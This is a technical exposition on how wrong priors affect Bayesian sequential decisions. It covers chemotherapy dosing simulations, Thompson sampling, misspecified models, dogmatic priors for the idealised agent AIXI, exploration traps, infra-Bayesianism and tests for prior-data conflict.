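A prior can have a large total variation distance from the truth and still lead to the right choice, as in the example of the website with the wrong frequency of busy days. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, propose a measure for repeated decisions that excludes such harmless errors. In their example, a doctor chooses among eight dose levels of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil over several treatment cycles. A cycle succeeds if the patient's total exposure to the drug falls within a target range. Before treatment, a model of how the body clears the drug uses a blood sample to recommend a dose, and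 this recommendation determines the prior over which dose is best.

The decision-weighted bias compares the model's predicted payoffs with the true ones after subtracting the average from each:

```
bias² = average over patients of
        Σ μ(k) [ (predicted payoff of k − predicted average)
                 − (true payoff of k − true average) ]²
```

Here k runs over the doses, μ(k) is the share of patients for whom dose k is best, and the averages are weighted by μ(k). An error adds nothing to the bias if it raises every predicted payoff equally or affects only a dose that is never best.

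The bias limits how much information the recommendation can contain about the best dose. If all eight doses are equally likely to be best, the initial uncertainty U is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. To reduce the number of cycles needed for a given average regret by a factor s, the recommendation must provide at least (1 − 1/s)U nats. Shufaro and colleagues derive the largest bias at which this is possible. For one measured quantity, with the bias expressed in the units of the measurement, it is

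```
critical bias = σ / √( exp( 2(1 − 1/s)U ) − 1 )
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity among patients. A designer can compute this threshold from published data before any trial. For the drug, σ is 0.316, so the critical bias is 0.49 for saving one cycle in twelve and 0.12 for halving the number of cycles. From published measurement errors and several simplifying assumptions, Shufaro and colleagues estimate the model's bias at 0.165. This rules out halving the number of cycles but leaves open whether the model can save one in twelve.

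A model with a bias below the threshold may still fail, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the information in a recommendation. In the simulation, that limit is 0.93 nats, but the actual recommendation contains 0.42. The conversion from information to cycles is also imprecise, because the upper and lower regret bounds match only up to constants and a factor that depends on the number of doses. Shufaro and colleagues therefore describe a difference of one cycle as too small for the bounds to resolve.

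Even to rule a model out, the designer needs to know the model's bias as well as the threshold. The bias depends on how each patient would have responded to every dose. No clinical dataset contains all of those responses, so the designer has to use a reference model to estimate them, and any error in the reference model can affect the result.

### The cost of overturning a confident wrong prior

A model that is accurate for most patients can be badly wrong for one. For example, some patients lack enough of the enzyme that breaks down 5-fluorouracil, and a model that omits enzyme levels will mispredict how fast these patients clear the drug. Shufaro and colleagues calculate a minimum loss for such cases. It applies to systems that are at least as likely to take action A as action B whenever the posterior gives A at least as high a chance of being best.

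Suppose the prior puts 80% on the wrong dose and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The odds of the wrong dose against the right one are then 28 to 1. The right dose succeeds 20 percentage points more often, and the system must identify it with 99% confidence. The minimum regret is

```
( 0.99 ln 28 + 2 ln(1/0.024) − 1 ) / ( 4 ln 1.5 )  =  6.0
```

Each wrong choice adds 0.2 to the loss, so this equals about 30 wrong choices. A full course of treatment in the example has only 12 cycles, so a patient could finish it before the system reached the required confidence.

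Most of this loss comes from the confidence requirement, not the prior. The formula averages two lower bounds from the proof. The first, about 14 poor choices, covers the time until the posterior stops favoring the wrong dose. The second, about 46, covers the evidence needed for 99% confidence and doesn't depend on the prior. If 90% confidence is enough, the combined bound falls from 30 to 15.

The part due to the prior grows only with the logarithm of the odds, whereas Liu and Li's worst case grows much faster. They differ because every use of the wrong dose in the dosing example produces disappointing results, which are evidence against the prior. In Liu and Li's poor-prior case, the favored action performs exactly as the prior predicts, so using it never exposes the error.

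### Simulated chemotherapy with a biased model

Shufaro and colleagues test their approach on simulated patients. They calibrate a simplified drug model on 2,000 of them and evaluate it on 10,000 others. The evaluation has one unscored cycle for the blood sample, followed by 11 scored cycles. To bias the model, they recalibrate it on only the patients who clear the drug unusually slowly or unusually fast. The table gives regret as the expected number of successful cycles lost.

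| Method | Regret with correct calibration | Regret with the most biased calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without the model | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Standard dose based on body surface area | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Model's recommendation in every cycle | 1.83 | 3.60 |
| Thompson sampling with a prior based on the model | 1.66 | 1.83 |

When the calibration is correct, the model alone provides most of the benefit, and learning from the results reduces regret only from 1.83 to 1.66. Learning matters much more under the most biased calibration. Following the biased recommendation in every cycle is then worse than ignoring the model, but Thompson sampling with the model-based prior still does much better than either method that doesn't use it.

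A fifth method measures the drug concentration and refits the model in every cycle. Its regret is only 0.73 with correct calibration, but at the most severe bias it does worse than the standard dose. Each refit uses the same biased model to interpret the new measurement, so the extra data do not remove the error.

The prior in this experiment is less wrong than the model behind it. Shufaro and colleagues use the calibration patients to count how often each dose was truly best after each recommendation, rather than simply putting most of the weight on the recommended dose. If the model regularly recommends one level too high, the prior favors the level below the recommendation, which cancels much of the bias. The result is therefore better evidence for checking a model's recommendations against known outcomes than for the claim that a wrong prior is harmless.

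That check would be difficult in a real clinic because it requires calibration patients whose best doses are already known, and only a simulation can test every dose on the same patient. Shufaro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their analysis covers a fixed set of doses and assumes that a patient's response to each dose stays constant, while real patients vary by about 20% between cycles and can accumulate toxic effects. The simulated reward also treats an overdose and an underdose as equally bad, although overdoses cause the severe side effects. They say clinical claims would need a prospective trial.

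### Simulations in which wrong priors barely mattered

In some problems, even a prior far from the truth seems to add very little loss. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (Cohen, He and Wang, 2026) simulates ten players, each controlling a randomly moving state described by two numbers. All the states drift according to the same unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Players incur losses for distance from their preferred positions and for the effort of control. Each player observes only its own state and periodically draws a new matrix from its posterior.

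The standard prior gives each entry of the matrix a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The true diagonal entries are −0.5, five standard deviations away. Cohen and colleagues compare this prior with one centred on the true matrix and one with a mean of 0.3 for every entry, which is eight standard deviations from the true diagonal entries. They report nearly identical regret curves for all three after rescaling. Changing the prior's standard deviation or correlations also made little difference. Priors with heavier tails or asymmetric shapes made the early results more variable but did not change the long-run growth of regret.

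These results are consistent with the worst-case bounds of Simchowitz et al. and of Liu and Li, which prove that some problems are very sensitive to the prior. The games lack the features that make those problems hard. A player knows its own control and can separate its effect from the drift, so the state's movement provides evidence about the matrix under almost any strategy. In the website example, article B looks best under the wrong prior and also keeps the error from showing up in the data, but no control in the games does both. The costs also change smoothly with the control, so a small error in the estimate raises the cost only slightly.

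The length of the simulation also matters, because the standard runs have 5,000 steps, whereas the website shows each user ten articles. Cohen and colleagues also check how fast regret grows by dividing it by √(T log T), where T is the elapsed time. This divisor is about 37 at the end of a standard run, so an extra early loss of 10 would raise the rescaled curve by only 0.27 at that point. A prior could therefore cause a noticeable initial loss without changing the curve much.

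The evidence that wrong priors are harmless in these games comes only from the simulations. Cohen and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √(T log T), but their theorem averages over matrices drawn from the player's own prior, so it assumes that the prior is correct. The simulations track the regret of just one of the ten players, in a game whose costs differ only slightly from player to player. If one of the available controls held the state at zero, the drift would barely affect the state, and a player whose prior favored that control would learn about the matrix as slowly as the website learns about article A.

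## When a wrong prior is never corrected

A website that rarely shows the better article learns slowly, but some systems never correct a wrong prior. Either the prior gives the true environment zero weight, which no data can change, or the weight is positive but the system never takes the actions that would reveal its error.

### When the truth has zero weight

When its prior is cut off at 2, the measuring system reports 1.76 after four readings that average 3, and its squared error is 1.55 instead of 0.36. If the readings keep averaging 3, the posterior concentrates just below 2. The error is still 1.02 after 100 readings and never falls below 1.

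The posterior moves toward 2 because that is the permitted value closest to the truth in relative entropy. To see why, take two wrong hypotheses, A and B, and let T be the true distribution of a single observation. For independent observations,

```
average change in the log-odds of A against B  =  D(T‖B) − D(T‖A)
```

per observation. If A is closer to T, its odds against B grow without limit. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, credit this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for models with infinitely many unknown numbers and characterize how fast the posterior concentrates. In such models the result is less automatic than for a short list of hypotheses. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified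 Models*, give examples in which it needs more than the usual condition, which is that the prior puts some weight on every neighborhood of the closest hypothesis.

The closest hypothesis need not lead to the best decision. Suppose that on any day a machine runs normally, has a minor fault or breaks down, and that a system has only two hypotheses about how often each happens:

| | Normal | Minor fault | Breakdown | Relative entropy from the truth |
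|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| Hypothesis B | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.154 |

Insurance costs 1 a day, and an uninsured breakdown costs 300. The true expected loss without insurance is 3 a day, so the system should insure. Under hypothesis A, the expected loss is only 0.3 a day, so a system that uses A does not insure. Hypothesis B is wrong about minor faults but still leads to the right decision, which is to insure.

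If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, the system computes an expected loss of 1.65 and buys insurance. But each day's outcome adds an average of 0.14 nats to the log-odds of A. After about eight days, the weight of A passes 74%, and the system stops insuring and then loses an average of 2 a day. More data worsen the decision while making the system more certain of A, with odds of about a million to one after 100 days. Judging the hypotheses by total variation distance instead would not help, because A is also closer to the true distribution on that measure (0.009 against 0.20).

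If the true frequencies had been on the list, even with a tiny weight, the system would eventually have recovered. But their log odds relative to A would have risen by only 0.014 nats a day, so overcoming initial odds of a million to one against them would have taken about 980 days.

### When the evidence never arrives

The machine's outcomes are visible whether or not the system insures. In other problems, the system sees the result of an action only by taking it. Suppose a system has H steps and two options. A known option pays 0.5 at every step. An unknown option always pays 1 with prior probability q, and otherwise always pays 0. A single try reveals which, so the system either tries the unknown option at the start or has no reason to try it at all:

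```
expected total if it tries first:    qH + (1 − q)(H − 1)/2
expected total if it never tries:    H/2
difference:                          ( q(H + 1) − 1 ) / 2
```

A Bayes-optimal system, which follows the plan with the highest expected total reward, therefore tries the unknown option only if q exceeds 1/(H + 1). If q does not exceed this threshold at the start, the system never tries the unknown option. Choosing the known option provides no evidence about the unknown one, so q stays the same, while the threshold rises as fewer steps remain to benefit from a discovery.

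With 100 steps, the threshold is 0.99%. A system with q = 0.5% never tries the unknown option, and if that option is good, the system forgoes 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. An unlimited lifetime does not solve the problem if the system discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, and the threshold is 1/11, the same as for ten undiscounted steps.

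Thompson sampling behaves differently. At each step it draws the "good" hypothesis with probability q and then tries the unknown option. With q = 0.5% it does so within 100 steps in 39% of runs, and with no time limit it is certain to do so eventually, after 200 steps on average. The following table gives the average gain over 100 steps, compared with always taking the known option:

| System | Unknown option good in 0.5% of environments | Good in 10% |
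|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, q = 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, q = 0.5% | −0.14 | 0.90 |
| Bayes-optimal, correct q | 0 | 4.55 |

Thompson sampling loses a little reward when the prior is right, because it runs tests that seldom increase reward. If the prior is far too pessimistic, those tests recover part of the resulting loss, but most of it remains at this horizon.

The threshold depends on the system being able to return to the known option. If the bad version of the unknown option is instead a trap, a system that tries it receives 0 on that step and every later one. Trying the unknown option first then has an expected total of qH, and the Bayes-optimal system tries it only if q exceeds one half, whatever the horizon. A prior under which every untested action is probably a trap can therefore stop exploration altogether.

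### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) turn this idea into a general construction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They apply it to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, though no computer can run it exactly. It seems well protected against a wrong prior because its prior gives positive weight to every environment that a computer could simulate.

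Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior of this kind and any computable policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history. They then define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, it produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. After the first departure from the policy, every reward is 0. The dogmatic prior gives the trap environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

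Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V be the discounted average reward that the agent expects from following the policy. Its choice at any step is then between

```
following the policy:      V                      (the same under both parts of the prior)
departing from it:         at most ε/(1 + ε)      (0 in the trap, at most 1 otherwise)
```

Whenever V is above ε, following the policy is the only optimal action. Experience cannot change this, because while the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior give every observation the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects almost nothing from it, because it then has little to lose.

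With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent sticks to any policy from which it expects more than 0.01 reward per step, so it could stay with an option that yields 0.5 when another yields 1. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task in which the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also earns a third of the possible reward, which is less than random guessing would. They also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some prior of this kind makes AIXI's total discounted reward nearly equal to the policy's in every environment.

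Every computable environment still has positive weight under this prior. For ε = 0.01, each keeps at least 1/101 of its ordinary weight, so the ln(1/w) limit on total prediction loss rises by at most 4.6 nats. This would barely affect a passive forecaster. AIXI's predictions for the actions it takes also converge to the truth. Its error is about the rewards for actions it never takes, which the limit doesn't cover because it applies only to observations the agent receives.

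Designers might never choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but a general rule to exclude it is hard to find. A universal prior depends on a reference programming language and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. One could require that programs from a standard language need only a few extra bits in the new one. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 would meet this requirement because it needs only seven, and the rule would also leave open which language is the standard.

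A milder version of the problem also affects ordinary priors. Leike presents a theorem by Orseau, who calls it the "good enough effect". For any prior over all computable environments, there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring and from then on receives 0.5 less reward per step than it could. The proof uses a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and an exploratory action that leads to a long stretch without reward. If the agent explored forever, it would learn to expect almost nothing from exploring and would prefer the safe action. So it must stop at some point, and in another environment that looks the same until then, exploring starts to give higher rewards just afterwards.

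*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the prior assigns a 50% probability to its reward staying at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the first step is worth 0.5875 per step on average, so the agent should explore early. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the reward stays at 0 forever is at least 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action, so the agent never makes one. If the risky action's reward rises to 1 at step 150, the agent misses out on 0.5 per step from then on.

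Leike and Hutter note, however, that the Bayes-optimal policy does converge to the best one in ergodic environments, where the agent can always get back to any state, if it gives weight to ever more distant rewards as time goes on. This agrees with the two-option example, where the threshold 1/(H + 1) falls below any positive q as the horizon grows. Leike adds that with a fixed discount factor, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in ergodic environments.

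### Added exploration and irreversible mistakes

The standard reply is that the decision rule is at fault, because a system that explores more than its prior recommends will eventually find its error. Leike describes BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's 2013 thesis that explores for a stretch of steps whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. If its planning horizon grows slowly enough, its average shortfall from the best available reward tends to zero in every environment to which its prior gives positive weight, however small. Leike also proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall tends to zero if it keeps each drawn environment for a whole planning horizon before drawing again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in 100 comes from the ordinary part of the prior, and such a draw can lead the agent to test other actions.

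These guarantees include no general bound on how long the agent will take to meet them. They also compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no action could do better there. A guarantee about total regret requires an environment that allows recovery from mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that regret then grows more slowly than the number of steps. According to the same paper, if recovery is impossible, regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps even for an agent that knows the environment and maximizes discounted reward.

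Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that an agent that approaches optimal behavior in every computable environment must try everything again and again, assuming the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent gave up some course of action after a thousand attempts, it would fail in a computable environment that had produced the same experience so far but where attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward forever.

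With probability 1, therefore, either a given event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction and each attempt carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe the other outcome as incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer cause its own destruction would have lost most of its abilities.

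In the two-option example, suppose the bad version of the unknown option is a trap, q = 1%, and the system runs for 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries the unknown option in 63% of runs. Even if the prior is exactly right, it loses on average 18 of the 50 units that the known option would have yielded. The Bayes-optimal system never tries the unknown option and loses nothing on average by its caution. Random tests protect a system from an overly pessimistic prior, but they cause large losses when the pessimism is justified, and the system cannot find out which case it is in without taking that risk.

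The theorem covers only agents that aim to be optimal in every computable environment. A designer can avoid its result by ruling out environments in which one more attempt brings endless reward, but the prior then gives those environments zero weight. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because Mentee may never discover a good action that the mentor avoids. It also requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster, and a prior that gives some weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

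### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Exploration cannot lead a system to a hypothesis that is not on its list. Dai and colleagues study this combination of problems in a paper from February 2026, revised in July. Their system uses Thompson sampling with two actions and two models, neither of which needs to be correct. They classify its long-run behavior by whether the models recommend the same action and by which model predicts better under each action, measured by relative entropy.

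If both models recommend the same action, the system always takes it. The posterior settles on the model that better predicts that action's rewards, but this doesn't affect behavior. The average regret is zero if the action is the better one, and otherwise equals the difference between the two actions' expected rewards.

If the models disagree, there are three cases, which Dai and colleagues illustrate with a firm that sets prices while learning about demand. Suppose the firm believes that raising the price by 1 reduces demand by 1. Its high-demand model predicts sales of 12 minus the price, and its low-demand model predicts 8 minus the price. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 4, the models predict sales of 8 and 4, and at a price of 6, they predict 6 and 2. The model with the closer prediction gains weight on average.

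| Case | True average sales at prices 4 and 6 | Model favored by sales at 4 | Model favored by sales at 6 | Long-run behavior | Average revenue lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 5.5 and 4.5 | low-demand | high-demand | settles on one price, partly by chance | 0 or 5 |
| Uniform dominance | 9 and 5 | high-demand | high-demand | settles on 6 | 6 |
| Self-defeating | 7 and 3 | high-demand | low-demand | switches between the prices forever | 5 |

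In the self-confirming case, each price produces sales that support the model recommending it. A price of 6 would bring in 27 per period and a price of 4 only 22, but random variation in early sales can lead the firm to charge 4, and further sales at that price then strengthen its belief in the model that recommends 4. The probability of settling at each price depends on the initial odds between the models and on the strength of the evidence.

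In the self-defeating case, each price produces sales that support the rival model. The posterior never stops fluctuating, though its long-run distribution is stable, so the price keeps changing even though demand is constant. With these numbers, the evidence at the two prices is equally strong, so the firm charges each price half the time. A price of 6 earns 10 less than a price of 4, which is why the average loss is 5.

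Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for uniform dominance, which is correct only if the winning model leads to the better action. In the table, the high-demand model predicts better at both prices, but the price it leads to brings in 30 per period instead of 36. The same failure occurred with the machine insurance, where the better-fitting hypothesis led to the worse decision.

The direction of the firm's error restricts which cases can occur. If the firm overestimates how strongly customers react to price, as in the first row, only the self-confirming case and uniform dominance are possible. If it underestimates the reaction, as in the other two rows, the self-defeating case is possible but the self-confirming case is not. Dai and colleagues suggest that a firm could diagnose which case it is in by checking which model best fits its sales data at each price. However, a firm that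 has settled on one price no longer collects data at the other.

For longer lists of models, Dai and colleagues give conditions that guarantee lasting fluctuation or the elimination of models, but these do not cover every problem. They also calculate that, if the direction of the evidence is random and symmetric, the probability that evidence from different actions could balance at all is 2^(1−m) for m models, or one in 512 for ten. A system with many wrong models will therefore usually discard most of them, though it may keep switching among the few that remain.

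### Whether a usable prior can contain the real world

Giving the truth zero weight can do lasting damage, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that outside simple models, every prior does this. The text introduces infra-Bayesianism, a framework whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. According to the introduction, an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can perform, and the real world takes more, partly because it contains the agent. Every hypothesis the agent can use is therefore false, and guarantees that require a grain of truth do not apply. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda led to the framework, describes Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

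A learner may not have to give a process zero prior weight just because the process is too complex to simulate. A reader of the introduction objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process without being able to simulate it. For example, suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group without any connections. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that submits a fully connected network of n points can tell the functions apart at once, because the first returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that this is true but mostly immaterial, since it is extremely implausible that a designer could specify a learnable list containing an exact description of the universe. That is a reasonable judgment about practical systems, but it doesn't prove that such a list is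 impossible.

A prior can also, in principle, contain a grain of truth when the agent is part of the environment it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The agents' hypotheses include all computable universes, and they include the truth even when several such agents predict one another. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Leike's earlier solution for interacting agents is limit computable, meaning that a program can approach the right answers but there may never be a way to tell how close it is. Neither construction provides a prior that a real system could use, so the argument still holds for tractable priors.

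The practical consequences are less clear, because a false hypothesis may be good enough. The infra-Bayesian introduction gives two examples with a system that assumes a coin of unknown but constant bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the system's predictions converge to 50%, which is the best approximation its prior allows. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the predictions never settle. At the end of each run, the system gives about two-thirds probability to the outcome that is about to stop, and it then guesses wrong for roughly the first third of the next run. It fails because its prior leaves out a simple hypothesis, not because the sequence is complex. Predicting that each flip will repeat the last one would be wrong only once per run and takes almost no computation.

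In the introduction's main example, a powerful predictor called Omega offers a bet to an agent called Bob. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and asks Bob one. Bob can decline or bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question, judges the bet by the worst of them, and declines.

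Bob can also stop losing money, as noted in the introduction, by accepting an odd causal structure in which his answer affects the truth. Suppose his list includes the hypothesis that any answer he gives will be wrong three times in four. This hypothesis is wrong about cause and effect, but it predicts his results correctly and doesn't require him to simulate Omega. It gains 0.13 nats per round on the hypothesis of even chances, and Bob stops betting once its weight reaches about 10%. Even if it starts at odds of a million to one against, that takes only about 88 rounds, during which he loses about $42.

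## Testing a prior against the data

A designer can check whether the data would be surprising if the prior were right, even though measuring the prior's distance from the truth would require knowing the truth. Statisticians call such a surprise prior-data conflict. Testing for this conflict exposes some bad priors, but a test can also pass a prior that makes decisions worse or reject one that improves them.

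### The tail probability

The statistician George Box proposed the prior predictive check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Together, a prior q(h) and a likelihood p(x | h) give every possible data set x a probability m(x) = Σ q(h) p(x | h) before any data arrive. Box used this distribution to criticize a model, and the posterior to estimate its unknowns. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all data sets no more probable than the observed one. If this total, the tail probability, is small, the data are surprising.

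Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, apply the check to the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown. In the running example, this is the average of the four readings, which equals the true value plus the average noise. If the prior were right, its variance would be 1 + 1/4:

```
standard deviation of the average    = √1.25 = 1.12
tail probability of an average of 3  = 2 × (1 − Φ(3/1.12)) = 0.007
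```

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An average at least this far from 0 would occur in 0.7% of cases under the assumed prior, so a 5% test rejects the prior.

The same method works for clicks. Evans and Moshonov use a prior for an unknown rate that averages 20% and puts most of its weight below 50%. Under this prior, the tail probability is about 0.0001 for nine successes in ten trials and 0.74 for one success in ten. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) applies the method to a problem in particle physics.

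*Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) points out a weakness: the tail probability can depend on how the analyst writes the summary. For example, replacing the average with its cube can change which values count as improbable. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this by measuring how far the data move the posterior away from the prior. In the running example, that distance depends only on how far the average is from 0, so the tail probability is again 0.007.

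### Telling a bad prior from a bad likelihood

Box's check tests the prior and the likelihood together, so a failure does not show which is wrong. Evans and Moshonov separate the two by proving that, given a sufficient statistic, the distribution of the remaining data does not depend on the prior. Anything surprising in the remaining data is therefore evidence against the likelihood.

Suppose the four readings are 2.2, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.9, so their squared deviations from the average add up to 1.5. With a noise variance of 1, a sum at least that large has a probability of 0.68, so the likelihood passes its check, although the prior fails its own at 0.007. Box's joint check gives 0.07 for the same readings because their ordinary scatter dilutes the evidence against the prior. If the readings were −1, 1, 5 and 7, the average would still be 3, but scatter at least that large has a probability of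 about one in a hundred million. Evans and Moshonov would then not test the prior, because they see no sense in doing so under a likelihood that has already failed.

The separation works only for errors that affect the scatter. If the true value is 2 and the instrument reads 1 too high, the readings again centre on 3 and scatter normally. The likelihood passes its check, and the instrument's error looks like an error in the prior.

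### Detection and break-even

In the running example, the prior is worse than none when the true value is more than 1.5 from 0. An average of 1.5 has a tail probability of 0.18, and a 5% test rejects the prior only if the average is more than 2.19 from 0. If the true value is 2, the test therefore rejects only when noise pushes the average past 2.19, which happens in 35% of runs. If the true value is 3, it rejects in 95% of runs.

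Extra readings narrow the gap between the two distances but never close it:

| Readings | Break-even distance | 5% test rejects beyond | Tail probability at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 | 1.96 | 0.16 |

According to *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019), the tail probability converges to the total prior probability of all values whose prior density is no higher than the true value's. With unlimited data, the test therefore measures how far out in the prior's tail the true value lies, but not whether the prior helps.

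The gap exists for every normal prior. With prior variance t and sampling variance s, the break-even distance is √(2t + s), and the standard deviation of the average under the prior is √(t + s). The break-even distance is therefore between 1 and √2 standard deviations, which puts the tail probability at break-even between 0.16 and 0.32. A test designed to reject at break-even would reject a correct prior in 16% to 32% of cases.

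The gap does little harm when there are many readings. At a distance of 1.9 and 100 readings, the prior passes the test and increases the error by only 1.6%. The gap matters when data are scarce, which is also when a prior has the most influence.

The test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a useful prior, when a system measures a long series of quantities. Suppose the true mean of the quantities is 1 and the prior mean is 0. With four readings of each quantity, using this prior is still slightly better than using none. But after 100 quantities, the overall average is about nine standard deviations from what the prior implies, and the test rejects the prior. A longer record makes the test more likely to reject a prior that is not exactly right, even if the prior is still useful.

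Evans and Moshonov distinguish statistical from practical significance. They suggest ignoring a conflict if replacing the prior with a noninformative one would barely change the conclusion. For their click-rate prior, 438 trials are enough to guarantee that this replacement shifts the most probable rate by less than 5 percentage points.

### Why a wide prior can hardly fail

Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises the tail probability from 0.007 to 0.15, so the prior passes the test. If the true value is 3, this prior is still slightly worse than using no prior, because its break-even distance is 2.87. With a standard deviation of 10, the tail probability is 0.76, and the test would reject the prior only if the average were more than 19.6 from 0.

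A prior this wide has almost no effect on the estimate, but it can distort other conclusions. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior just to avoid conflict, because this biases the analysis. For example, suppose a system has to decide whether the quantity is exactly 0, and the readings average 1, which is two standard errors from 0. If the alternative to 0 is a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, the readings favor exactly 0 by 2.7 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the ratio is about 270 to 1. The wide prior spreads its probability over so many distant values that it predicts the actual readings badly.

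Even a uniform prior can fail under some designs. If a website shows an article 100 times and gets one click, a uniform prior on the click rate has a tail probability of 1, as it would for any other number of clicks. If the website instead shows the article until the first click, and that click comes on the 100th showing, the tail probability is 0.01. Both designs give the same posterior. Evans and Moshonov explain that a uniform prior gives weight to rates arbitrarily close to zero, which makes little sense for a design that assumes a click will eventually come.

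### Sequential tests as bets

A 5% test is valid for one data set of a size fixed in advance. If a system tests its prior separately on each of ten quantities, it has a 40% chance of rejecting a correct prior at least once. Systems that run continuously need a test that stays valid whenever they check it.

In a betting test, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the assumed prior's predictions, using those of a fallback prior R. After n observations the capital is the likelihood ratio

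```
capital = m_R(x₁, …, xₙ) / m_Q(x₁, …, xₙ)
```

If the data follow the assumed prior's predictions, the expected capital stays at 1, for the same reason that the inverse posterior weight of the truth has a constant expected value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The system rejects its prior when the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) calls this kind of capital, whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops, an e-process.

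Being able to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. In this example, the fallback has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. After four readings that average 3, the capital is 8.3, so the betting test does not reject the prior that failed the fixed-size test. If further readings keep averaging 3, the capital approaches 18, the ratio of the two prior densities at 3. Even with unlimited data, the betting test rejects only if the true value is more than 3.04 from 0, compared with 1.96 for the fixed-size test.

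In a series of quantities, the capital from one carries over to the next. When the true mean is 3, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 2.5 nats per quantity, so it usually passes ln 20 = 3.0 nats after one or two. When the true mean is 1, it shrinks by about 0.2 nats per quantity, because the fallback predicts worse than the slightly wrong prior. The capital starts to grow at a mean error of 1.28, close to the break-even error of 1.12 for average squared error. A designer can therefore learn more about whether a prior is worse than none from a bet against a vague fallback than from a tail probability.

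Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, separate the validity of such tests from their efficiency. Any fallback keeps the false-alarm rate below δ, but the speed of detection depends on how well the fallback predicts the data. A gambler who has to learn a good fallback from the data predicts poorly at first. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) proposes a way to size early bets under this uncertainty and reports that the method rejects more false hypotheses than earlier strategies.

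The fallback must make each prediction before the observation arrives. A fallback fitted afterwards to the average of all the readings would eventually beat every prior, even a correct one. In the running example, its capital after n readings is at least √(n + 1), so the test would reject any prior by the 399th reading.

### Confidence sets that remain valid under a wrong prior

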